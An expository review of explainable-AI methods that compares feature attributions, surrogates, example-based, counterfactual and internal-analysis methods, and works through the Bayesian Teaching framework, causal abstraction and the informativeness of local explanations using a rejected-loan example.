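# Frameworks for decomposing and comparing explanation methods in explainable AI

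## What explanation methods are and why they are hard to compare

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies how to help people understand what an AI model does and why. Most current models are hard to understand because nobody writes their decision rules. A training procedure adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the data, and the resulting rule is too large for a person to read. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were easier to explain because people had written their rules by hand, and a program could list the ones behind a given diagnosis. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) connects the field's recent growth with a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018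 and raised the question of whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and often one of its outputs, and produces something meant to help a person understand it. Researchers have published hundreds of them. The methods differ in several respects at once, so it is hard to tell which differences a comparison between any two of them reflects.

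### One rejected loan, five kinds of answer

Suppose an applicant asks why a bank's model turned her down. She earns £30,000 a year, has held her job for eight months and has never missed a payment.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. The applicant might see that her income counted heavily against her, her short employment somewhat against her, and her payment record in her favour. For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the scores drawn over the picture form a saliency map. The best-known attribution method for tabular data is probably SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. SHAP measures how the model's expected output changes as each feature's value becomes known,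 and averages that change over every order in which the features could become known. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's average output and its output for this applicant.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, either everywhere or near one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts of it and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few terms to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation. The loan applicant again receives a list of features with numbers beside them, so LIME looks like a feature attribution method even though it is built on a surrogate, and the two families overlap.

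Methods that explain by training examples would show her past cases. ProtoDash, for instance, picks a small, varied set of earlier applicants who resemble her, while influence functions estimate how much individual training cases affected the trained model.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, but would have offered it at £45,000. They define a counterfactual as a change to some variables that alters the score while all other variables stay constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. They point out that such an explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, without describing the model's internal logic,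 so the bank can provide it without disclosing the model.

The fifth family analyses internal components. One method of this kind, TCAV, trains a simple classifier to distinguish inputs that show a human concept from inputs that do not, based on the activity they cause inside the network. This gives a direction in the network's internal space that represents the concept, and the analyst can then compute how the output responds to a small push along it. An engineer at the bank might discover that the model has formed something like a concept of precarious work and that this concept lowers scores, but the applicant could do very little with the finding.

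All five answers could correctly describe the same model, and each concerns a different fact about it: how much each feature contributes to a score, how the model behaves near one input, which past cases resemble this one, what the most similar approved input would be, and what the network represents internally. Asking which answer explains the refusal most accurately makes little sense until someone specifies what the applicant is supposed to learn.

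### The basic vocabulary

The literature often distinguishes post hoc explanations from intrinsically interpretable models. An explanation is post hoc if a separate analysis produces it after the model has been trained, as LIME and SHAP do. A model is intrinsically interpretable if people can read it directly, as they can a small decision tree or a short list of rules. The model's size matters. Schwalbe and Finzel note that users may find a very large decision tree complex even though each node is easy to grasp, and Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about linear models with hundreds of significant features.

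A local explanation concerns one output, or the model's behaviour near one input, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Neither can replace the other without further argument, because a feature that strongly affects decisions across all applicants may make no difference to the decision about a particular applicant.

Model-agnostic methods only need to feed inputs to a model and read its outputs. Model-specific methods need access to the model's internals or work only for certain architectures. For example, a gradient-based saliency map requires a model that has gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. The label often describes a method's implementation more than its underlying idea. SHAP has a version that can query any model and a faster one that uses the structure of decision trees. The Contrastive Explanations Method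 (CEM) looks for features that are sufficient to keep a decision and features whose absence the decision depends on. Schwalbe and Finzel classify CEM as model-agnostic, but IBM's explainability toolkit lists its implementation under methods that need the model's internals.

The distinction between faithfulness and fidelity causes more trouble. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, whether or not anyone understands it. Fidelity is how often a person using the explanation correctly predicts the model's output. An explanation can have one without the other. A complete printout of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful but would help almost nobody predict anything, while a rule of thumb may help a person predict well even if it has little to do with how the model reaches its outputs. Researchers use the terms loosely. Schwalbe and Finzel use both words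 for faithfulness, and their nearest term for fidelity is "effectiveness", meaning how closely a person's mental model matches the thing explained. Ribeiro and colleagues also use "local fidelity" to mean faithfulness in the neighbourhood of one input. Two papers' fidelity scores may therefore not be comparable, because one may measure how accurately an explanation reflects the model and the other how well people predict the model's output.

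### Taxonomies built from labels

Most attempts to organize the field combine labels of this kind into a taxonomy. The largest is Schwalbe and Finzel's survey of surveys. They searched for work published from 2010 to 2021, reviewed more than 70 surveys of XAI, merged terms that meant the same thing, and arranged the result in the order someone would build an explanation system. The first branch covers the problem, which includes the task the model performs and how interpretable the model already is. The second covers the properties of the explaining procedure, including its inputs, its outputs, whether the user can interact with it, and any mathematical constraints on it. The third covers metrics, divided by whether measuring them requires no human judgement, human judgement on a simplified task, or people using the full system in its real application.

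They then classified more than 50 methods by the seven criteria they found most significant in the literature: the task, the form of interpretability, whether the method is model-agnostic, whether it is local or global, what aspect of the model it explains, how it presents the explanation, and the type of explanation.

Other schemes divide the field in similar but not identical ways. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) sorts methods along six dimensions, one of which is the type of problem (explaining a whole model, inspecting one of its properties, explaining a single outcome, or designing a transparent model from the start). *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents IBM's toolkit and a small decision tree of questions that leads a user to a suitable class of methods. By 2022 there were enough taxonomies for Speith to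 review them in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. Speith argues that relying on a single taxonomy may not be enough, and discusses three remedies: a new taxonomy that incorporates the old ones, a database of methods, and a decision tree for choosing among them.

*Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) makes a harsher criticism, that existing taxonomies "rely primarily on subjective preferences", and therefore proposes a mathematical foundation for the categories. The criticism seems too strong, because whether a method needs access to a model's internals is a fact about a given implementation. An auditor who can only send queries to a bank's model can use that fact to rule out every method that needs gradients. Labels work well as filters, but the methods that remain are still hard to compare.

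### What labels leave out

In Arya and colleagues' decision tree, saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all follow the same path. Each is a static, post hoc explanation of the model rather than the data, and explains one output in terms of features. Schwalbe and Finzel's table puts LIME and SHAP in one row, and CEM's row differs only in specifying image inputs. Yet the loan applicant would learn from SHAP how much each feature moved her score, and from a counterfactual what would have got her the loan. She could know all her SHAP values without knowing whether another £2,000 a year would be enough.

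Arya and colleagues discuss almost exactly this situation, using three people at a bank. A loan officer is checking a recommendation, a rejected applicant named Bob wants to know what he could change, and an executive wants assurance about the model overall. Their tree separates the three well, directing the officer to similar past cases, Bob to features and the executive to a global surrogate. For Bob, they then pick CEM, which suits his question, but the tree itself does not favor CEM over SHAP. CEM was the method in IBM's toolkit that fit Bob's branch, and the toolkit's eight algorithms at the time included neither SHAP nor LIME.

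Credit law provides an even more similar pair of explanation methods. US lenders that refuse an application must state specific reasons, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares these "principal reasons" with counterfactuals. Both are local, and both pick out a few features of one application and leave out the rest. The official commentary on the regulation suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, where the average is for either all applicants or those who only just passed. A counterfactual instead compares the applicant with the decision boundary, the line between refusal and approval.

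Suppose an applicant scores 40 points below the average for length of credit history and 10 points below it for income, makes up most of the difference on other factors, and misses the pass mark by 5 points. The principal reason for her rejection is credit history. A counterfactual search that treats years of history as hard to change will select income instead, since a modest raise would be enough for her to pass. Barocas and colleagues conclude that the two approaches "serve fundamentally different goals". Principal reasons serve to justify the decision, on the view that a person deserves to know which factors dominated it. Counterfactuals show how to get a better result next time, but an applicant who receives only the counterfactual may never learn that her short history counted heavily against her.

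The labels also don't specify who an explanation is for. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) considers the explanation that a bank refused person A because her credit score was similar to person B's, and judges that this might help an engineer but offers the applicant almost nothing. Arya and colleagues argue that similar cases are what a loan officer needs. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) makes a similar division in its own credit example, with rules for data scientists, typical cases for loan officers and contrastive explanations for customers. These pairings are plausible, though Arya and colleagues base theirs on an imagined scenario, not on observing loan officers. The label "example-based" applies whether or not the explanation helps the person who receives it. Schwalbe and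 Finzel explicitly place the analysis of use cases, including the recipient's background, outside the scope of their taxonomy.

*Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) points out that each thing in a true hierarchy belongs to exactly one class. But a hybrid method that first computes SHAP values and then uses them to guide a search for counterfactuals belongs to at least two. Zhong (2026) observes in *GFGE* that such a method can carry several valid labels, none of which indicates the order of its steps or the assumptions behind those steps.

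### From labels to choices

Adding labels to a taxonomy can distinguish more methods, but the labels still describe finished methods from outside. Entries for "answers a what-could-I-change question" and "suits a lay recipient" would separate the loan cases, and Schwalbe and Finzel's full scheme is already much richer than the seven columns of their table. Yet if two methods differ on six labels and users do better with one of them, the labels don't show which difference was responsible or whether that feature could be transferred to the other method.

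A decomposition lists the choices that every method must make and describes each method by how it makes them. For example, Lundberg and Lee show that LIME and SHAP can share one formula, in which a linear model imitates the complex one on altered inputs. The formula leaves open how to measure the imitation's errors, how much weight to give each altered input, and how heavily to penalise complexity. LIME uses rule-of-thumb settings for these, while one particular setting of the three makes the same regression return Shapley values. Both methods square the errors, so two methods that shared a row of a table now differ in the weighting and the penalty. A researcher can change one of these while holding the other fixed and see what happens.

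The line between taxonomies and decompositions is not sharp, since anyone can turn a list of choices into a list of labels by naming the options. In practice, they differ because a decomposition requires an answer to every choice for every method. A taxonomy of algorithms can be good even if it omits the recipient. But if a decomposition includes the question "how will the recipient reason from this?", every method has some answer, even if its designers never considered the question. For example, a bank that sends an applicant a bar chart of SHAP values is assuming that she will read the bars as shares of a score, not as a list of things to fix.

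Lundberg and Lee's three settings cover only the mathematics, so they cannot reveal that assumption. A decomposition of whole explanations needs broader categories. One possible scheme has four: what the recipient is meant to understand, what she sees, how she is assumed to reason from it, and the rule for selecting one explanation from the possible ones.

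## The four-part scheme and how existing methods fit it

Yang, Folke and Shafto proposed this scheme in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They call its parts, in that order, the target inference, the explanation, the explainee model and the explainer model. Bayesian Teaching, a theory that began as an account of how people teach each other, connects the four parts in a single equation.

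### From human teaching to explainable AI

Most theories of learning assume that a learner's evidence arrives more or less at random. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, asked what changes when a teacher picks the evidence. Suppose the concept is a hidden rectangle on a board, and the teacher may show the learner two points inside it. All points inside are equally true examples, but two near opposite corners rule out most of the smaller rectangles the learner might have considered, while two near the centre rule out far fewer. A good teacher therefore picks points near opposite corners, and to see that they are better she has to predict what the learner will conclude.

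The model also describes how learners draw inferences. A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can conclude more from two corner points than from the same two points drawn at random. In three experiments, participants played the roles of teacher and learner, with concepts defined by rules, by typical members and by causal structure. The model predicted their choices and inferences well.

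*Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang and Shafto, 2017) applied the theory to machine learning. Training takes a model from data to conclusions, so Yang and Shafto proposed working backwards from the conclusions to a few training examples that would lead someone to them. Machine teaching, a related approach, picks the single best set of examples, while Bayesian Teaching gives every set a probability, which also shows how close other sets are to the best one.

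Yang and Shafto use a "one-step approximation" that keeps only part of the human theory. The teacher predicts what the learner will conclude, but the learner doesn't consider why the teacher chose the examples. People who know that someone chose the examples to help them may therefore conclude more than the model predicts.

In the 2017 version, an explanation could only be a subset of the training data. Yang, Folke and Shafto dropped that restriction, so an explanation can also be a saliency map, a list of weights or a whole decision tree. This lets them apply the scheme to explanation methods in general.

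### The equation

The equation gives the probability that the explainer will choose a particular explanation x in order to convey the target inference Θ:

P_T(x|Θ) = P_L(Θ|x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ|x′) P(x′)

The subscripts T and L stand for teacher and learner. P_L(Θ|x) is the explainee model, which gives the probability that the modelled recipient reaches Θ after seeing x, taking into account what she is assumed to believe beforehand. P_T(x|Θ) is the explainer model. The sum runs over every candidate x′ in the pool Ω, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to one.

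The designer sets Ω in advance. Yang and colleagues suggest, for example, limiting the number of images in an explanation to avoid overloading people, or restricting a saliency map for a chest X-ray to the lungs. P(x) is the prior, which expresses how much the explainer favours a candidate before considering its effect on the recipient. It usually penalises complexity, for instance by giving shallow decision trees a higher prior than deep ones, but it can also reflect how hard an explanation is to produce.

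Suppose a bank has three candidate explanations of a refused loan. The long one would lead the modelled applicant to the target inference with probability 0.9, the medium one with probability 0.6 and the one-line version with probability 0.3. Each figure is the probability of the same conclusion given different evidence, so the three don't need to add up to one. If the priors are equal, the explainer divides each figure by their total, 1.8, and so chooses the long explanation with probability 0.50, the medium one with probability 0.33 and the one-line version with probability 0.17.

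Now suppose the bank favours simplicity and sets the priors at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying each prior by the matching figure gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.15. Dividing these by their sum, 0.51, gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.29. The one-line version is now almost as likely to be selected as the long one, although it is only a third as likely to get the point across. The designer's choice of prior can therefore affect the result as much as the explainee model does.

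The result also depends only on how the candidates compare with each other. If all three explanations were ten times less effective (0.09, 0.06 and 0.03), the explainer would choose them with the same probabilities. A high P_T therefore doesn't show that an explanation works. To judge that, the designer has to look at P_L, which is only as accurate as the assumptions about the recipient.

Most explanation methods minimise a loss function, a number measuring how far a result is from what the designer wants, with no explicit probabilities or recipients. Yang and colleagues bring these methods into the scheme by splitting the loss into two steps. The first turns the explanation x into a prediction Θ′ of the same kind as the target Θ, and the second measures the distance between Θ′ and Θ. They treat a small distance as a high probability that the learner reaches the target.

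Logarithms confirm the translation, because the x that maximises P_L(Θ|x)P(x) also minimises −log P_L(Θ|x) − log P(x). The first term behaves like an error and the second like a complexity penalty, and machine learning methods very often minimise a sum of this kind.

### Five methods taken apart

The scheme fits best when a method's designers started from it. Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, trained a classifier on 484 photographs of children showing six emotions. The classifier uses probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which places each photograph at a point in an abstract space and represents each emotion by a mean position. The target inference is that mean, and the explanation is a set of three photographs. The modelled recipient is a second PLDA that is given the layout of the space and how much faces vary, but not the means,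 so it estimates each mean from the three photographs. The 89 photographs that the classifier labels happy form more than 113,000 possible trios. The explainer gives every trio the same prior and, when the aim is to help, picks the one with the highest probability.

The explainee model affects which photographs are chosen. Because she has only three examples, the modelled explainee shifts her estimate from their average towards the centre of the space. If the emotions differ from each other about as much as faces differ within one emotion, she shifts it a quarter of the way. The best three photographs therefore have an average a third further from the centre than the true mean, so that her shifted estimate matches the true mean. A method that looked for the three most typical photographs would miss this slight exaggeration.

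*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduces MMD-critic, which also explains with examples. It uses a kernel function to measure how similar images are, and from these similarities calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between a small set of images and the full data. The method looks for prototypes that make this distance small, and then for "criticisms", images that the prototypes represent badly. In Yang and colleagues' decomposition, the target is the distribution of one class's data. The modelled recipient forms her idea of the class from the kernel similarities to the images she sees, and the explainer picks the prototypes that bring her idea closest to the target.

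Criticisms fit the scheme less well. Yang and colleagues treat them as a separate sub-target, for which the explainer makes the recipient's distribution differ as much as possible from the true one. Taken literally, this would be an attempt to mislead the recipient. Kim and colleagues instead want criticisms to show people what the prototypes leave out, so that they build better mental models. That requires a recipient who can treat some images as typical and others as exceptions, but the modelled recipient treats every image as typical.

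*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) produces saliency maps for image classifiers without access to their internals. It covers an image with many random masks, runs the classifier on each masked version, and averages the masks, weighting each by the classifier's confidence in the label. It creates the masks by enlarging small random grids, partly because hiding pixels independently can make the classifier's scores jump unpredictably.

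*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) derives the same kind of map from the teaching equation. The target is the classifier's label for the image, and each candidate explanation is a mask. P_L is the probability that the classifier gives the masked image that label. The explainer averages the masks, weighted by P_T, instead of picking the best one. In a photograph of seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any single goldfish would score well, but the average reveals all seven. The method differs from RISE only in how it draws the random masks.

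Suppose an image is divided into a left and a right half, and all four masks are equally likely. The classifier's score for "goldfish" is 0.9 when both halves are visible, 0.7 with only the left, 0.2 with only the right and 0 with neither. RISE scores each half by the average result when it is visible, which gives 0.80 for the left and 0.55 for the right. The teaching equation instead divides the sum of the scores when that half is visible by the total of all four scores, 1.8, which gives 0.89 and 0.61. Both calculations make the left half about 1.45 times as important as the right, so the maps differ only in scale.

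The "learner" in this derivation is the classifier that the map is supposed to explain, and it is missing only the hidden pixels. A person looking at a saliency map, by contrast, can usually see the whole image but doesn't know how the classifier works.

For SHAP, Yang and colleagues take the model's prediction for one input as the target and the feature weights as the explanation. The modelled recipient adds the weights to a base value. This doesn't single out SHAP's weights, because any weights with the same sum lead the recipient to the same prediction. For example, if the base value is 0.5, the model's output is 0.8 and there are two features, the recipient reaches 0.8 with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, but also with 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.4 and −0.1.

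Lundberg and Lee get a unique answer by imposing three conditions. Local accuracy requires the weights to add up to the output. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to have zero weight. Consistency requires that a feature's weight not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three, once the analyst has decided how to represent an absent feature.

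Yang and colleagues describe missingness and consistency as constraints that the learner model assumes. This seems wrong for consistency, which restricts how the designer may calculate weights, not how anyone reads them. The condition compares the weights for two different models, but a loan applicant looking at a bar chart sees the weights for only one.

Once only one candidate is left, the numerator and denominator are equal, so P_T is 1 whether the recipient reaches the target with probability 0.9 or 0.01. A different decomposition would avoid this by using the regression version of SHAP and asking the recipient to match the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. Some weights would then fit better than others. The scheme doesn't specify which of these two recipients to use for SHAP.

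The last method, from *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), turns a neural network into a soft decision tree. Each branching point compares the input with a learned pattern, called a filter, and calculates the probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Yang and colleagues take the network's predictions on a set of inputs as the target and the tree as the explanation. The explainee model measures how closely the tree's predictions match the network's, and the prior favours trees that spread inputs evenly over their branches.

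Here the explanation is also the learner's parameters, so the scheme assumes that anyone who sees the tree can run it perfectly. Frosst and Hinton's tree for handwritten digits had a depth of 8 and therefore 255 branching points, each with its own filter. To understand one classification, a reader needs only the filters along one path, but the modelled recipient uses the whole tree without effort or error.

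The original purpose was also different. Frosst and Hinton added the preference for even branches because training otherwise got stuck on trees whose branches sent almost all inputs one way. The preference improved accuracy, and they don't claim that it makes trees easier to read. They also intended the tree to replace the network, and trained it on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions. The tree classified 96.76% of test digits correctly, compared with 94.45% for a tree trained on the true labels alone and 99.21% for the network. The tree and the network must therefore disagree on at least 2.45% of the digits, so studying the tree shows exactly how the tree works but only approximately what the network would do.

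| Method | Target inference (Θ) | Explanation (x) | Explainee model | How the explainer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDA teaching | Mean position of each category | Three training images per category | A PLDA that estimates the means from those images | Highest probability |
| MMD-critic | Distribution of one class's data | A small set of training images | Kernel similarity to the images shown | Closest match for prototypes, greatest mismatch for criticisms |
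| RISE | The label the classifier gives an image | A mask over the image | The classifier itself, run on the masked image | Weighted average of all masks |
| SHAP | The model's prediction for one input | One weight per feature | A sum of the weights | Only one candidate meets the conditions |
| Soft decision tree | The network's predictions on a set of inputs | The tree | The same tree's predictions | Closest match, with a preference for even branches |

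### A human recipient or a relabelled loss function?

Of these five methods, only PLDA teaching had an explicit model of a learner from the start. For the others, Yang and colleagues identified a component of the mathematics that could serve as one. They may have discovered an assumption about people, or they may only have renamed a loss function.

The case for relabelling is fairly strong. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes RISE completely as the model's mean prediction when a given pixel is included, without mentioning a learner. Petsiuk and colleagues probably didn't intend their method to contain a theory of its human reader. They argue for "keeping humans out of the loop" when evaluating saliency maps, because a classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it. A good map should then show the road, even if people would look at the car.

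The scheme is also too easy to satisfy. Suppose someone trains a second neural network to copy the first and offers its millions of parameters as the explanation. The target is the first network's predictions, the explainee model is the second network, and P_L is close to 1, so by the scheme's measure the recipient understands almost perfectly. Yet no person could learn anything from those parameters. Yang and colleagues would presumably exclude this explanation through Ω or P(x), since they say that explanations should be easy to process. But then those two terms, rather than the explainee model, represent the human recipient.

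Yang and colleagues accept much of the premise. They write that in much of the literature the learner model "is embodied as a loss function". They reply that every explanation method has a learner model, explicit or implicit, and that researchers should make it explicit so they can test it. If the assumed learner reasons differently from real users, the explanations will be unreliable and confusing, and nobody will know why. On this view, discovering that RISE puts the classifier in the recipient's place is useful because researchers can then ask whether people resemble the classifier in the relevant way.

 

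Yang, Vong and colleagues selected example images using a modelled recipient built from the network they wanted to explain. They reasoned that the network could stand in for people because it learned from human labels and reproduces them well. This reasoning is weakest when the network makes a mistake, which is when people most need help, because the network then departs from what people would say and a recipient that shares its parameters is a poor stand-in for them. In their experiment, the modelled recipient's score predicted how well people anticipated the network's classifications only on images that the network classified correctly.

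The reply seems right that anyone who shows a person an explanation assumes something about how that person will read it, but that doesn't mean the assumption can be recovered from the loss function. A doctor might take the bright region of a saliency map to be the part of the scan that the network used, or the part that shows disease. Neither reading is about what label the network would give if it saw only that region.

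The decomposition can leave out choices that help the reader but aren't part of the loss function. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves of their tree made it marginally more accurate, but they used only the most probable leaf, because otherwise the explanation would include every filter in the tree. This choice helps a human reader more than anything in the training objective does. Yang and colleagues run into the same problem with LIME, whose weights are turned into a picture of highlighted features before users see them. They note that this step is, strictly speaking, another Bayesian Teaching problem, but they leave most of its components unspecified.

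A new name can still be useful if it leads to a testable prediction. The PLDA recipient predicts how likely people are to agree with the classifier after seeing particular photographs, and Vong and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.49) between these predictions and people's actual answers. Researchers could test RISE's supposed recipient in a similar way by showing people masks with high and low values of P_L and comparing their guesses about the label. Yang, Vong and colleagues varied the predicted helpfulness of their example images in this way, but for saliency maps they varied only whether people saw one and how it was drawn.

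## The target inference and the form of the explanation

An evaluator can judge how well a recipient has reasoned from an explanation only after settling what she was supposed to conclude. That conclusion could be anything from a single output to the algorithm that a network carries out internally.

### From one prediction to an internal mechanism

The narrowest target is one prediction, such as the refusal of one loan. The bank can tell the applicant directly that she was refused, so a method with this target, such as RISE or SHAP, is only useful if the recipient also learns something about other cases.

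A wider target is the decision boundary near one input, meaning the small changes that would reverse the decision. LIME approximates this boundary. The model's behaviour over a whole dataset is a still wider target, which Frosst and Hinton's tree imitates. Yang and colleagues suggest that a designer can also reach this target through a curriculum of single cases. A longer curriculum covers more of the model's behaviour but takes more effort to study.

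Other targets lie inside the model. Latent variables are quantities that a model infers or learns but nobody observes directly, such as the mean position the PLDA classifier gives each emotion. A mechanism is the series of steps from input to output. Mechanisms are the hardest target to define, because a network's weights and activations already describe every step, but in a form nobody can follow.

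*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. It treats both as causal models, in which rules determine each variable's value from the values of others. An alignment gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and a map that translates their activity into the variable's value. It ignores the remaining neurons. The algorithm is a "constructive abstraction" of the network if running the network under an intervention and translating the result always gives the same answer as running the algorithm under the corresponding intervention. An intervention here forces a group of neurons, or the matching variable in the algorithm, to take a chosen value.

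Geiger and colleagues use the example of a task with four shapes in two pairs. The correct output is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to work this way, with four neurons for each check.

Suppose the input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the output is False. An interchange intervention runs the network on a second input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair doesn't match, and copies the activity of the four "first pair" neurons into the original run. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the output should change to True. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the network and the algorithm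 give the same output. If both runs use the same input, the intervention changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs.

Geiger and colleagues also prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Merging values affects how useful an explanation is. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

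The definition covers faithfulness but not whether anyone can understand the result. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit (a part of a network that performs some task) counts as an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

More seriously, the definition can be too easy to satisfy. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually transform a network's activations before aligning them, most often with a rotation or another linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible transformation and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm perfectly. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task that requires identifying a sentence's indirect object, using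 language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the accuracy must have come from the transformation.

Restricting the transformation to linear maps avoids this result but requires assuming that networks encode concepts linearly, and growing evidence suggests that they encode some concepts in other ways. However, Sutter and colleagues found that simpler transformations were enough as training progressed, which suggests that the complexity of the map carries some information. For now, "the algorithm this network runs" is a definite target only if we also assume something about how the network stores information.

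### How a use case fixes the target

Yang and colleagues argue that the designer should derive the target from what the user needs to do. In their example, a doctor wants to know why a classifier diagnosed cancer in a particular patient. The relevant target is the decision boundary around that patient's scan, which would help her more than the overall distribution of cancer scans. The designer could show her masks that change the classifier's answer from positive to negative, or labelled scans from both sides of the boundary.

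The chief radiologist at the same hospital has to decide which scans the classifier can handle alone and which a radiologist should see. She needs to understand the whole decision boundary, particularly where it is wrong. Yang and colleagues formulate this task as two nested problems. The inner problem is to explain the boundary around single scans, and the outer problem is to select a set of these local explanations that together cover the whole boundary.

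An evaluation can also go wrong when an explanation's target does not match its use. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to use LIME's explanations to decide which of two classifiers would generalise better. LIME's target is one classifier's behaviour near one input, which has little direct bearing on that choice. Yang and colleagues suggest targeting the difference between the two classifiers' predictions instead.

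They also distinguish auditing a model from learning about the world with its help. An auditor usually knows the right answers and wants to predict the model's outputs, including its mistakes. Someone working with a model may be less accurate than it is and wants to get the answer right. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat scans from portable machines as cancerous, because sicker patients are more often scanned in bed. An auditor should learn to expect a cancer diagnosis for every portable scan. A trainee doctor who learned to expect cancer in every patient scanned that way would diagnose patients less accurately than before.

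Experiments with saliency maps suggest that their usefulness depends on what people are asked to infer. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and separated tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting its biases, from tasks about the image, such as classifying it with the AI's help. The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little effect, but saliency maps helped less often in tasks about the image. When they did help in those tasks, it was usually because the AI was right, whereas in tasks about the AI they helped mostly when it was wrong. Averaging over both kinds of task would hide this difference, so a claim that saliency maps help people is not very informative unless it specifies what they help people infer.

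### What an explanation rules out

Most uses of an explanation require the recipient to learn how the model behaves on inputs other than the one explained. Whether the explanation contains that information is a mathematical question, separate from whether people understand the explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) answers the mathematical question for several popular methods on tabular data.

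In this framework, the recipient starts with a set F of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. When she learns the prediction for an input x₀, she can discard every function that gives a different prediction there, leaving the set F_predict. The explanation then lets her discard every function for which it would be wrong, leaving F_explain.

An explanation is "non-trivial" if it rules out at least one further function. To be "informative", it must also narrow down what the model could predict elsewhere. Take a random sample of n inputs and list every combination of predictions that the functions in F_predict could give on them. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a sample on which F_explain allows fewer combinations:

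Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

Here S is the sample, and the vertical bar restricts the functions to the inputs in S.

The gradient of a shallow decision tree shows why the second condition is needed. A tree's output is constant except for jumps at its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at x₀ is non-trivial because it rules out trees with a cut exactly there. But moving the cut slightly gives a tree that fits the explanation and makes the same predictions on the sample, so the recipient learns nothing about other inputs.

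Günther and colleagues prove that common methods, including anchors, fail in this way whenever the set of possible models is rich enough. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £35,000 and less than a year in the job", reported with the share of matching inputs that receive the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | The slope is limited and can change only at a limited rate |
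| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth or any continuous function, if a closer counterfactual might exist | The depth has a known limit, or no closer counterfactual exists |

The proofs of the negative results share one idea. For any function that gives the right prediction at x₀ and any finite sample of other inputs, a rich enough set of functions also contains one that makes the same predictions on the sample but differs in tiny regions between the sample points. These differences can be chosen to produce whatever explanation the recipient saw. For a gradient, bending the function very close to x₀ is enough. SHAP values depend on a much larger part of the input space,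 but a deep tree can adjust them using leaves so small that they contain no sample points.

A limit on the model's complexity removes this freedom. Suppose the applicant knows that the bank's model is a tree with only two levels of questions, so it has at most four leaves and gives at most four different scores. From her own refusal alone, she can't rule out that three other applicants also received refusing scores, all different from hers and from each other. If the bank then shows her a counterfactual that would be approved, its score would have to be a fifth, so she can rule out that combination. She couldn't do this if the tree's depth were unlimited, because another leaf could provide the fifth score.

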